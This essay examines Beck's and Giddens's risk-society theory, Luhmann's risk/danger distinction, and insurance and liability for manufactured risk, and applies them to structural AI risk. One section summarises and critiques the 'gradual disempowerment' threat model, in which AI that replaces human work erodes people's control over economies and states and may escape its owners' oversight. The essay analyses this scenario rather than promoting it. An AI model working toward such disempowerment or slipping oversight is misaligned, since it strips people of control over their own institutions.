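# Manufactured Risk and Organized Irresponsibility: Risk-Society Theory and Structural AI Risk

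## Beck, Giddens and the idea of a risk society

A risk society is one whose central conflicts concern dangers it has produced itself, such as nuclear accidents, contaminated food and a warming climate. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) coined the term in the 1980s, and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens (born 1938) developed a closely related account a few years later. Introducing Beck's essay collection *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, his publisher described the risk society as an epoch in which the dark sides of progress increasingly determine what society argues about. Both men thought that these dangers come from the success of science and industry, and that institutions designed for older problems handle them badly.

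### The authors and their books

Beck began as a sociologist of work and occupations, and he was teaching at Bamberg when *Risikogesellschaft* appeared in 1986. He had finished the manuscript some weeks before the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April of that year. The historian Gabriele Metzler notes in *Demokratisierung des Risikos* (2010) that he added a second preface shortly before printing. In it he placed Chernobyl last in a series of catastrophes that included two world wars, Auschwitz, Nagasaki, the Harrisburg reactor accident of 1979 and the Bhopal gas leak of 1984.

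Most of the cases in the main text are closer to home, such as dying forests, pesticide residues in mothers' milk, and lead in children who lived near factories. West German experts discussed these as questions of chemistry and regional averages. In *Risk Society* (English translation 1992), Beck objected that an average can hide the people most at risk. If one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. In the same way, a lead level that is harmless "on average" could be deadly for a group whose diet, work or housing nobody has looked at.

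The book sold some 60,000 copies in its first five years, according to the sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, who introduced the translation. Very few works of postwar social science have reached that figure. It was translated into more than 25 languages, according to *Personal Data*, Beck's biographical page at LMU Munich, where he held a chair from 1992. In 2011 he sat on the ethics commission that advised the German government on nuclear energy. His second book on the theme, *Gegengifte* ("antidotes", 1988), is subtitled "organized irresponsibility", his name for a condition in which risks have identifiable authors but nobody has to answer for them.

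Beck called *Risk Society* "projective social theory", written "without any methodological safeguards", and compared himself to an observer in the early nineteenth century trying to make out an industrial age that had hardly begun. The book therefore offers little systematic data and is better read as a set of forecasts with an argument attached. The forecasts date from 1986, so they can now be compared with what has happened since.

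Giddens came to the subject from a different direction, general social theory. He had made his name chiefly with an account of how people's actions and social structures produce each other, and he turned to risk and trust in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). Lash and Wynne found the parallel with Beck remarkable because the two had worked mostly independently. In May 1998 Giddens, by then director of the London School of Economics, gave a lecture on risk there to an audience of lawyers. The *Modern Law Review* published it the following January as *Risk and Responsibility* (Giddens 1999). Giddens began with mad cow disease, the losses at the Lloyd's insurance market, the trader who ruined Barings Bank, global warming, red wine and falling sperm counts. He argued that in each of them science and technology had pushed people onto a frontier that nobody fully understands. The lecture is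 short, and its definitions are tidier than Beck's.

### Risk and hazard, external and manufactured

Giddens distinguishes "risk" from "hazard" (or "danger"), though the words are near synonyms in everyday English. People experience a hazard as given, whether they think God sent it or take it for the way of the world. A possible harm becomes a risk when people try to control the future and so treat the harm as something their decisions can affect. For example, hail that ruined a medieval peasant's harvest was a danger, but the same hail is a risk for a modern farmer who chooses between two seed varieties and decides whether to buy insurance.

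Giddens argues that people in the Middle Ages faced hazards but had no notion of risk, and that the word came into use with Western explorers sailing into unknown waters. This history is slightly too simple, because medieval merchants already used the Latin word *risicum* when they settled who would bear a loss at sea. But that only slightly weakens his distinction between hazard and risk, since one would expect people to start treating danger as a matter for decision in shipping contracts.

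Giddens then divides risk into external and manufactured risk. External risk comes from outside and strikes individuals unexpectedly, but it occurs often enough across a whole population for actuaries to predict how many people will suffer. Examples include illness, disability and bad harvests. An insurer cannot tell which farmer will lose a crop, but can use decades of records to estimate how many will and set a premium. Giddens describes the welfare state as applying the same reasoning to sickness and unemployment through public insurance.

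Manufactured risk comes from human development, especially science and technology, and there is little past experience from which to calculate it. Giddens's main example is BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds because farmers gave cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. Shoppers in 1998 could not use a record of past cases to decide whether to eat beef. Giddens thought the danger to health looked slight, but he could not rule out an outbreak among people five, ten or twenty years later. With external risk, people don't know who will be hit, whereas with manufactured risk they may not know how large the harm is, or even whether there is any.

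The boundary between external and manufactured risk moves. Giddens points out that some of the storms behind the losses at Lloyd's were perhaps not "natural", because a changing climate may have contributed to them. The same is true of the farmer's drought. Harvest failure was a model external risk while past weather was a fair guide to future weather, but human activity has since altered the weather. Giddens calls this change the end of nature, by which he means that at some point in the last fifty years people began to worry less about what nature could do to them and more about what they had done to nature. He pairs it with the end of tradition, by which he means that fewer people live lives laid out for them by custom, so they have to make their own decisions about marriage, work and even diet.

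Beck uses the word "risk" more loosely than Giddens does. He once defines it as a systematic way of dealing with the hazards that modernization brings about, which would make it a kind of calculation or policy. A page later he writes that by risks he means above all radioactivity, along with toxins and pollutants in air, water and food, which are physical things. He also grants that Columbus took risks, but he calls them personal and associates them with bravery, unlike a threat to all life on Earth. In most passages Beck means by "risk" what Giddens calls manufactured risk, which is the clearer term and the better one to keep.

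### Simple and reflexive modernization

Beck and Giddens also share an account of how societies reached this point. Simple modernization, which Beck's translator calls "classical", is the change from a feudal and agrarian order to an industrial one. It acted on things outside itself, namely inherited rank, religious authority and a nature still to be mastered. In reflexive modernization, the same process undermines industrial society itself. Beck insists that this is a result "not of the crisis but of the success of modernization". The undermining happens mostly through side effects, whether or not anyone reflects on it. Beck hoped that reflection would follow, but "reflexive" does not mean that society has become thoughtful, as many readers assume.

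Nuclear power shows both stages. In simple modernization, a reactor is one more step in mastering nature and producing wealth. Industrial societies had also developed a routine for industrial accidents whose damage was limited in place and time: engineers estimated the odds, insurers priced them, and courts awarded compensation. According to Beck, a reactor accident breaks this routine. It can harm people who live far away or are not yet born, and atomic plants are "not privately insured or insurable". Insurers do cover reactors up to a capped sum, so the quotation is too strong if taken literally. But no private policy covers the full cost of an accident like Chernobyl, which is enough to support his argument that industrial success has produced a danger that industrial society's safety arrangements cannot contain.

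Beck thought the change was still under way. He wrote that West Germany had been entering the risk society since the early 1970s at the latest, while conflicts over wages and wealth continued alongside the new ones. In his account, the change required both that productivity and the welfare state had reduced genuine material need, because hungry people will tolerate a good deal of pollution, and that hazards had grown to an unprecedented extent.

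### Beck's five theses

Near the start of *Risk Society*, Beck sets out the argument in five theses:

1. The typical modern risks escape the senses and often do irreversible harm, so people at first know of them only through claims to knowledge, and scientists, lawyers and the mass media gain power by defining them.
2. Risks partly follow the lines of class, but sooner or later they also strike those who produce them or profit from them, and they cross national borders.
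3. Risks do not break the logic of capitalism, because they are big business: one can satisfy hunger, whereas the demand for protection has no natural end.
4. People can possess wealth, but risks merely befall them, and so what people know about risks takes on a new political importance.
5. Once society recognizes a risk, matters that used to be a company's own affair, such as how it runs a plant, become political, and a catastrophe can redistribute power and authority.

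Much of the argument depends on Beck's claim that risks are invisible, which is open to the objection that anyone can see smog and dying trees, two of his own examples. Beck's answer is that people can see the damage in these cases but not its cause, which determines who is to blame. Establishing the cause takes expert judgment, and a dead tree becomes a risk of modernization only when somebody connects it with a power station.

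Beck ends the list by calling risk society "a catastrophic society", in which the state of emergency threatens to become normal. Giddens, by contrast, told his audience that a risk society is "not intrinsically more dangerous" than earlier forms of social order. He said it is more preoccupied with the future and with safety, and that this preoccupation generates the notion of risk. He also thought that writing like Beck's neglected the attractive side of risk, which investors and mountaineers know.

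Readers who treat Beck and Giddens as holding a single theory tend to miss a real disagreement between them. Beck's version includes a claim about the size of the hazards, so a long decline in deaths from technology would count against it. Such a decline would not count against Giddens's version, because people can become safer and more anxious at the same time. Giddens's version is easier to defend but gives less reason for alarm. The two agree about where the new dangers come from and that institutions have trouble assigning responsibility for them.

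### Luhmann's alternative

Beck and Giddens sort harms mainly by whether they come from nature or from human development, while a third sociologist, Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), sorts them by whose decision people attribute them to. Luhmann defines risk as the possibility that a decision attributable to a decision-maker will have unexpected, unlikely and detrimental consequences. Danger is possible damage from any outside source, and for the person exposed to it, someone else's decision is as much an outside source as an earthquake.

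*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction between risk and danger with standard examples. A sixteenth-century captain who chooses to cross the Atlantic takes the risk of meeting pirates, while for a slave aboard the same ship they are a danger. Rain was a danger until umbrellas became common, but now anyone who leaves theirs at home takes the risk of getting wet. A government that builds a nuclear plant takes a risk, while people across the border live with a danger. A government that gives up nuclear power also takes a risk, because it then depends on other sources of energy.

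The same reactor is thus both a risk and a danger, depending on who is looking. Satoshi Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* applies Luhmann's idea of an "attribution conflict" to the dispute over who and what caused the Fukushima accident. The distinction also applies to BSE. While the public knew nothing of the disease, feed producers and ministers were taking a risk and people who ate beef were in danger. Once newspapers reported it, shoppers had to decide whether to buy beef, and so took on some of the risk themselves, although nobody had made the beef safer.

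Luhmann also complained that Beck's term covered mainly technological risks, although people also run risks when they invest, marry or choose a career. This criticism applies less to Giddens, who discusses financial markets and divorce. Like Luhmann, Giddens says that risks exist only where there are decisions to take. Luhmann adds a distinction between those who decide and those who are merely affected by the result. The phrase "manufactured risk" tends to hide this distinction by suggesting that society as a whole produced the risk. Paaßen and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. An organization that uses an AI system to make decisions takes a risk, while for the people affected by those decisions the system is a danger, usually one they cannot easily avoid.

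### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI commonly name three sources of risk, usually citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm. Structural risk arises from how AI, incentives and environments shape each other, and changing one agent's behaviour would barely reduce it.

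The older sociology and the newer debate overlap on structural risk, and this overlap raises two questions. How closely did Beck and Giddens anticipate harm without a culpable actor, meaning a person or organization that both caused the harm and deserves blame for it? And do their predictions about conflict between experts and the public hold for AI?

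## Manufactured risk and unintended side effects

Beck explains the new dangers as side effects, meaning harms that arise while firms, farmers and governments pursue something else, usually wealth. His account can be set out in four steps, and one of his examples, fertilizer in West Germany, shows how each leads to the next.

Farmers use fertilizer to raise yields. According to Beck, they used 143 kilograms per hectare in 1951 and 378 in 1983, and grain yields doubled. At first, hardly anyone asks about the fertilizer's side effects. Criminal courts give the accused the benefit of the doubt, and Beck jokes that here progress gets it, which in practice means ignoring possible harm.

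When damage appears, officials and producers treat it as a "latent side effect", a status Beck calls "a type of license". Anyone who uses the phrase admits the harm but excuses it as unforeseen and unwanted.

Meanwhile the damage accumulates. In 1985 West Germany's council of environmental experts reported that hardly any nitrate from fertilizer had yet reached the deep groundwater used for drinking water, because the subsoil broke most of it down. The council did not know how this breakdown worked or how long it would last, and it feared that nitrate would reach the deeper layers years or decades later. A finding like that makes fertilizer use a public matter rather than one for the farmer alone to decide.

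In the last step, the institutions that promoted the practice have to deal with its results. After each scare, ministries and industries promise safety again and back the promise with measures Beck describes as cosmetic or real. The nitrate case went roughly as he expected. In 2018, more than thirty years after the council's warning, the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had not done enough to keep nitrate out of its water.

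This sequence involves no revolution. Beck writes that industrial society leaves the stage "on the tip-toes of normality, via the back stairs of side effects".

### Success as the cause

Beck traces these dangers to the success of modernization. On his account, people produce them by doing their jobs properly, so replacing a careless manager or strengthening a weak inspectorate would not remove them.

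The cooling agents known as CFCs are a good illustration. Refrigerator makers adopted them around 1930 because the older gases could poison people or catch fire, and CFCs did neither. But the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them drift intact into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. The chemists Rowland and Molina put forward this hypothesis in 1974, about 45 years after the discovery of CFCs. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, uses the case to show that nobody could have suspected the danger at the start. (He garbles the science a little. He has the damaged ozone layer changing the climate, whereas CFCs warm it mainly because they are greenhouse gases themselves.)

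The claim fits some of Beck's other cases badly. At Chernobyl, operators disabled safety systems on a reactor with a serious design flaw, and "failure" seems the right word. His thesis is more convincing for slow pollution from products that work than for accidents.

### Two meanings of reflexivity

Beck and Giddens both call modern society reflexive, but they mean different things. Beck means only that the results of a society's actions affect the society itself, so the thinning of the ozone layer was an example even before anyone had measured it.

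Giddens uses "reflexivity" to mean that people constantly examine what they do and revise it in light of what they learn. *The Consequences of Modernity* gives the example of divorce. People considering marriage today know roughly how often marriages fail, which affects whether they marry and what they expect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was reflexive in Giddens's sense, because governments agreed to cut CFC production in response to what chemists had found.

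In the ozone case, the damage came first and the learning followed. Beck's concept does not guarantee that learning will follow damage. Giddens's concept does not guarantee a good outcome either, because people who act on new knowledge change the situation it described.

### The railway timetables of 1914

In the AI debate, the closest match to Beck's mechanism is harm from technology that works as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. European armies planned to mobilize by train, on schedules so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This left little time for diplomacy in a crisis. The trains ran as planned and nobody misused them, but on this interpretation they helped cause and widen the First World War.

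Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, and there is good reason for doubt. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser wanted to send his army east against Russia only, and his chief of staff, Moltke, told him it was impossible. After the war Hermann von Staab, the general who had run the railway division, wrote a book arguing that his staff could have done it. If Staab was right, the generals' belief that the timetables could not be changed constrained them more than the timetables did.

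As with CFCs, the harm came from people doing their jobs well. But nitrate builds up in the ground, whereas the timetables changed what it made sense for each government to do. Every general staff intended to mobilize rapidly. The unintended side effect was that with all of them mobilizing rapidly, there was no time to think, and a single more cautious general would hardly have changed that.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar danger from AI, though they leave open how plausible the scenario is. By improving how data is collected and analyzed, AI might let one nuclear power track another's missile submarines. The second country, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

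### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious argument of this kind concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. These large systems currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
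2. People keep the systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
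5. The systems affect one another, so a company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, and the regulation into more economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens for the first step, but they draw on his 1984 general social theory rather than his work on risk. Their argument depends mostly on the second step. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably well off. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

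Gradual disempowerment is a very pure case of Beck's danger from success because it doesn't require anyone to do anything unusual. A company that hands decisions to AI is keeping up with its competitors, and the economy may grow quickly the whole time, which would hide people's loss of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, markets and cultures cannot be relied on to check one another, because a remedy in one system can put more strain on another. For example, if governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, this solves the economic problem but makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

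Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more serious objection. He points out that all the feedback in the argument makes matters worse and that people appear in it mostly as onlookers. Yet disruptive technology has repeatedly met organized resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the film and television writers who struck over AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but reply mainly that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion.

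Jedlička is right that the process would not be smooth, and his objection makes a single global outcome less likely. But it is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost even though mill owners still needed workers. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in the third step they no longer do. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while employers still need human labour.

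The argument also doesn't fully account for ownership. If AI systems reliably serve their owners, then some people stay in charge, and the result looks more like rule by a few rich people than the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI work may be too fast and complex for anyone, including the owners, to oversee. That is possible, but the argument then depends on AI systems that do not quite do what their owners would want, which is closer to the older worry about misaligned AI than the paper's framing suggests.

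Gradual disempowerment also differs from Beck's sequence at the end. In Beck's account, voters, customers and courts eventually force institutions to deal with the harm they caused. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, that pressure wears away, so Beck's last step might never come.

### Foreseen side effects

The excuse Beck describes for latent side effects combines two claims, that nobody foresaw the harm and that nobody wanted it. But people can foresee a harm without wanting it. A motorist knows that driving produces exhaust fumes but does not intend them, since the trip would serve its purpose just as well without them.

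The sociologist Robert Merton's classic 1936 essay on the subject, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, asked why people fail to foresee what their actions will lead to. Besides ignorance and error, he named the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people can want a result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow. Much of what Beck calls latent seems to have this cause, which lies between not knowing and not caring. Beck himself complains that the authorities kept licensing toxic chemicals that they could have restricted long before. Those officials can hardly have been unaware that the chemicals were toxic.

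A side effect can be foreseen and still be unintended, but those who cause it can no longer plead ignorance. This matters for AI because its developers have announced many of the dangers in advance. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading laboratories also publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models. If one of the harms they have named occurs, they cannot say that nobody foresaw it, though they can still say that nobody wanted it and that their rivals would have gone ahead anyway.

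But the latent stage does not disappear entirely. People can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing the form it will take, much as the council in 1985 knew about nitrate but not when it would arrive. If rising incomes conceal a loss of influence, that loss could stay latent for years, even though researchers have described it in print. An early warning may also help a risky activity continue, if the public takes the warning as a sign that someone is managing the risk.

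### Deliberate harm

Beck built his theory around harm that nobody wants, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not fit it. In his 2006 lecture, he therefore separates ecological and financial dangers, which he treats as side effects, from terrorism, which he calls an intentional catastrophe. Terrorists deliberately exploit the weak points of modern societies, so chance and accident no longer explain the harm.

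Misuse of AI can be both an intended harm and an unintended side effect. Someone who uses a chatbot to help make a poison intends the harm and is the culprit. But the company that trained the model wanted it to be good at chemistry, and the help it gave poisoners was a by-product. Similarly, the hijackers in the terrorist attacks of 2001 intended the harm, but airlines had built up their fleets for transport, and the fuelled aircraft's usefulness as weapons was a side effect.

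Beck comes close to this point himself when he warns, in the same lecture, that genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence, increasingly in combination, undermine the state's monopoly of force and open the way to an "individualization of war". People would kill deliberately in such a war, using means that had spread unintentionally. His contrast is therefore better for classifying motives than technologies, which it classifies badly. When someone uses a model as a weapon, the user intends the harm, but for the maker it can be a side effect.

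### Nuclear pools and AI exclusions

Private insurance offers one of the few direct tests of Beck's theory, because we can look up which risks insurers will cover. In the 2006 lecture, he says that the consequences of the new risks are in principle incalculable and that money cannot compensate for the worst of them. If he is right, private insurers should refuse to cover these risks.

The history of nuclear insurance supports him in part. No single American insurer would cover a reactor in the 1950s, so insurers formed pools that together offered 60 million dollars of cover. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added 500 million dollars of government money and capped liability. Today the pool provides 500 million dollars per site, and after a larger accident all reactor operators have to contribute, which brings the total to roughly 16 billion. The Japanese government puts the cost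 of the Fukushima accident at over 20 trillion yen, several times that total. Insurers now have almost seventy years of experience with reactors, and the size of the possible loss is a bigger obstacle for them than a lack of data.

Insurers began to limit their coverage of AI risks in 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any learning system trained on data that can create content, such as text, images and code. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI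 Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability, which applies even to a customer's failure to spot AI content made by somebody else.

Such wording could remove a good deal of cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points out that AI now drafts marketing materials and screens job applicants, and expects disputes over what the exclusions mean. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies have not bought separate AI cover. Her company supplies underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in this gap. But Allen (2026), in *The Insurance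 Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also sees a retreat, and proposes four government measures to build a market for AI cover.

The lawsuits that worry insurers are mostly about ordinary matters, so insurers' wariness does not prove Beck right. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related suits rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, with patents, copyright and privacy among the leading subjects. Insurers are wary because they have few past claims to base prices on, which makes this a manufactured risk in Giddens's sense. It is not a catastrophe in Beck's sense, because money can compensate for harms such as copyright infringement.

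A lack of past claims can also be temporary. The law firm Fenwick compares AI with cyber attacks, which older policies covered by default because the wording did not mention them. Insurers then excluded cyber attacks, and later sold separate cover for them. Insurance for AI may be developing in the same way. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks rather than exclude them.

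Insurers could probably learn to price the risk of a faulty chatbot. They would find it much harder to cover a failure in one widely used model that hit thousands of policyholders on the same day, because insurance depends on most policyholders not claiming at once. An AI disaster on the scale of a nuclear accident would exceed insurers' capital. Gradual disempowerment is uninsurable because the loss would not occur on any particular date, and no policyholder could show which part of it was theirs.

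### Is the break overdrawn?

Several sociologists think Beck draws too sharp a line between calculable and incalculable risks. In *Catastrophe Risk, Insurance and Terrorism* (2004), Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle examine how insurers dealt with terrorism after 2001. Some insurers withdrew at first, but others sold cover without good statistics by capping payouts, sharing the risk with other companies and relying on a government backstop. In this view, insurers had always worked partly by guesswork, so Beck overstates how much calculation went into insuring older industrial risks. Nuclear insurance pools, which also cap payouts and share losses, fit this criticism well.

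Beck's 2006 lecture offers material for a reply. He concedes that people could explain, anticipate and control even global risks if they could deal with each one separately, but he denies that they can, because ecological, medical and financial risks interact and change as they cross borders. He also argues that compensation has no purpose after an irreversible change to the climate or to human genes. Here he follows the French theorist François Ewald, who thinks that precaution replaces compensation when compensation fails.

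The point about irreversible harm is the stronger of the two, since an insurance payout does not restore a ruined climate. The point about interaction preserves the theory only in a weaker form. All risks interact to some extent, including the harvest failures and illnesses that Beck and Giddens treat as calculable, so manufactured risks differ from these only in degree. That claim is more defensible than the one Beck made in 1986, but it no longer supports the idea that a new epoch has begun.

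## How institutions organize irresponsibility

Beck's term "organized irresponsibility" describes how nobody has to answer for a harm, even when scientists can calculate it well. For example, doctors may have counted the sick, and the whole town may know which chimneys the dust comes from, but no court orders anyone to pay.

Giddens points out that "responsible" can mean being the author of an event, acting in an ethical or accountable way, or being liable for the result. Under organized irresponsibility, people and organizations are responsible for a risk in the first sense, but no one "is held specifically accountable". For example, a company that makes a weedkiller is responsible in the first sense for traces of it in the groundwater, but may not be liable to the people who drink the water.

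In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Beck insists that one can assign responsibilities for such risks, but they are spread across business, science, politics and law. Each is officially responsible for its own part (*Zuständigkeit*), and nobody can hold any of them responsible for the whole (*Unzurechenbarkeit*). Beck calls this combination "responsibility as impunity".

The sociologist Maria Grazia Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, divides responsibility into attributability, which means that one can trace a result to somebody's action, and accountability, which means that this person has to answer for it. The division is useful, but Galantino also describes organized irresponsibility as a condition in which nobody can identify who caused the harm. This claim is stronger than Giddens's and fits fewer cases, because people can locate factories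 and ministries keep records of what they license. It is better to say that people can still identify, at least roughly, who caused the harm, but that accountability fails.

The phrase "organized irresponsibility" predates Beck's use of it. Galantino finds it in *White Collar* (1951) by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who thought that people in earlier societies could see who had power over them, while modern employees and citizens face remote organizations. Mills was writing about power in general. Beck applied the idea to physical harm and described the rules that let those who cause it escape responsibility.

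### General complicity

Beck's first mechanism is the division of labour, which Beck illustrates with contaminated farmland, where each party can pass the blame to another. The farmers who spread the chemicals seem the obvious culprits, but they can reply that European agricultural policy put them under so much pressure that they had to overproduce to survive. The companies that make the fertilizer and treat farmers as a captive market may be to blame instead, but they sold only what the authorities had licensed. The authorities had scientific support for calling the production harmless, and officials do not till the soil, so the blame returns to the farmers.

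The circle is hard to break because every reply in it is partly true. Beck concludes that a highly specialized division of labour produces "a general complicity" and with it a general lack of responsibility: "Everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause."

That last step does not follow, since one cause among many is still a cause. Beck is describing the excuse rather than endorsing it, but "general complicity" makes the guilt sound more evenly spread than it is. A farmer who gives up fertilizer loses money and changes almost nothing, while a ministry can change what every farm in the country does.

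Blame for the dying forests shifted in a similar way. While West Germans suspected bark beetles or a careless forestry office, no industry risked being blamed. Once they suspected air pollution, they could trace sulphur dioxide to coal-fired power stations and exhaust fumes to cars, but both industries could reply that the pollutants had blown in from a neighbouring country.

Beck later developed this argument against Luhmann, who held that modern society consists of separate systems, each with its own terms. Business works with prices, politics with majorities, law with guilt and science with truth. A polluted river doesn't fit fully into any of these systems, so each handles only the part that fits its terms. Beck accuses Luhmann of making global risks vanish, as if not talking about pollution could remove it. This reading is harsh, because Luhmann's point was that society reacts to a danger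 only when people communicate about it, not that the danger is imaginary. But Beck accepts much of Luhmann's diagnosis. He calls global threats a "coproduction" of science, business and politics, and concludes that the systems cannot cope with problems they themselves created.

### Proving who made whom ill

Courts and regulators usually ask for proof that a particular polluter caused a particular illness. Beck objects that modern pollution seldom allows such proof, because smoke comes from many chimneys and illnesses such as bronchitis have many possible causes. People who insist on strict proof therefore dismiss most of the harm, even when they are honest.

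He adds that scientists and residents have different reasons to fear mistakes. Scientists who wrongly announce a danger damage their reputations, so good scientists demand strong evidence. Residents may get liver damage or cancer if experts wrongly tell them not to worry. The stricter the standard of proof, the fewer risks anyone officially recognizes, and the more unrecognized ones build up.

Suppose a district normally has 100 cases of a lung disease each year. Ten polluting plants open, and the number rises to 180. Nothing else has changed, so pollution accounts for the 80 extra cases. But the disease looks the same whatever its cause, so doctors cannot tell which 80 patients pollution made ill. For any one patient, the chance that pollution caused the illness is 80/180, or 44 per cent. English and American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, which means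 a probability above 50 per cent. Under that standard, all 180 patients would lose if they sued, even though pollution made 80 of them ill.

If pollution multiplies the number of cases by *R*, the chance that it caused any one of them is (*R* − 1)/*R*. Pollution is more likely than not to have caused a given case only if *R* is above 2, so polluters escape liability under that standard until they have more than doubled the number of cases.

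If pollution gets worse and the number of cases reaches 250, the chance that pollution caused a given case is 150/250, or 60 per cent, which is enough. But a patient has to sue a particular plant, and each plant's share of that chance is only 6 per cent. A single plant that emitted all the pollution would lose every lawsuit. If two plants each emitted half, each would have a share of 30 per cent, and both would win if the court considered them separately.

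A plant manager could even argue that closing the plant would be pointless. With 180 cases a year, closing one plant in ten would prevent about eight cases, but the yearly total typically varies by about thirteen by chance alone. Nobody watching the figures for a year or two could be sure that the closure had helped.

The patients' real position may be somewhat better or worse than it appears from these numbers. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland points out that pollution can bring forward an illness that a person would have developed later anyway. Counting extra cases can miss those people, so 44 per cent may be too low. But German judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a claim is true, a stricter test than "more likely than not".

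### The Altenstadt glassworks

*From Industrial Society to the Risk Society*, published in English in 1992, describes Beck's best-known real case, from Altenstadt, a small community in the Upper Palatinate in Bavaria. Penny-sized flecks of lead and arsenic from a lead-crystal factory had fallen on the town. Fluoride vapours had turned leaves brown, etched windows and made bricks crumble, and residents suffered from rashes, nausea and headaches. White dust poured visibly from the factory's chimneys, and nobody denied its source.

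On the tenth day of the trial, the judge nevertheless offered to drop the charges in return for a payment of 10,000 marks. It helped the factory that three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants. Beck bitterly concludes that the more firms pollute, the less any one of them has polluted. The ten plants support his conclusion, because smoke that was enough to convict one plant was not enough to convict two.

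The case is slightly awkward for Beck's argument. Everybody could trace the dust to the factory, so the judge knew who had caused the damage. The other glassworks were a mitigating factor rather than a complete defence, and the factory had to pay 10,000 marks. But that sum was trivial compared with the damage, and the factory could treat it as a cost of doing business. Beck adds that 13,000 investigations of environmental crime in West Germany in 1985 led to only 27 prison sentences, 24 of them suspended. That comparison leaves out fines, the usual penalty for such offences, so it makes the courts look less active than they were.

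### Acceptable levels

Governments set limits on how much of a substance may be present in air, water or food. Beck grants that these limits may prevent the worst harm, but he also calls them "blank checks" to poison people a little. If a company stays below the limit, it officially has not poisoned anyone, regardless of how much of the substance its customers take in.

The limit then determines whether anyone has to answer for a harm. Beck reports that children often suffered from pseudo-croup, a swelling of the airways, when the air contained 200 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre for a short time. The West German limit was twice that, and four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable. At 350 micrograms, children could fall ill while the authorities still counted the air as clean.

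Regulators derived many limits from experiments on animals, and Beck doubts that this gave them the knowledge they claimed. His example is TCDD, the dioxin that escaped from a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy in 1976. Guinea pigs are ten to twenty times more sensitive to it than mice, and three to five thousand times more sensitive than hamsters. Regulators extrapolate from animals to people with a "safety factor", which Beck compares to filling in a lottery ticket. The comparison is unfair, because toxicologists commonly divide the highest harmless dose in animals by a hundred, which is crude but cautious. This rule can still fail when species differ in sensitivity by a factor of several thousand.

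Beck makes two stronger complaints. The first is that regulators had limits for pesticides, but other poisons could go into food without any. Assessing a new compound took three or four years, and companies could go on using it in the meantime. The second is that regulators set limits one substance at a time, while people take in all of them together. Beck imagines a gang of poisoners standing before their victim and telling the judge that each of them stayed below the acceptable level. The ten plants could make the same defense if they all complied with their permits.

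Regulators have since begun to deal with this problem. In 2020, more than thirty years after Beck's complaint, the European Food Safety Authority published its first assessments of the cumulative risks from pesticides that affect the same organ. Beck also overstates how much a limit protects producers in law. In many American states, a company that complied with every regulation can still lose a negligence suit. A limit protects producers most before any suit begins, because people who learn that their water is within the limits rarely consult a lawyer.

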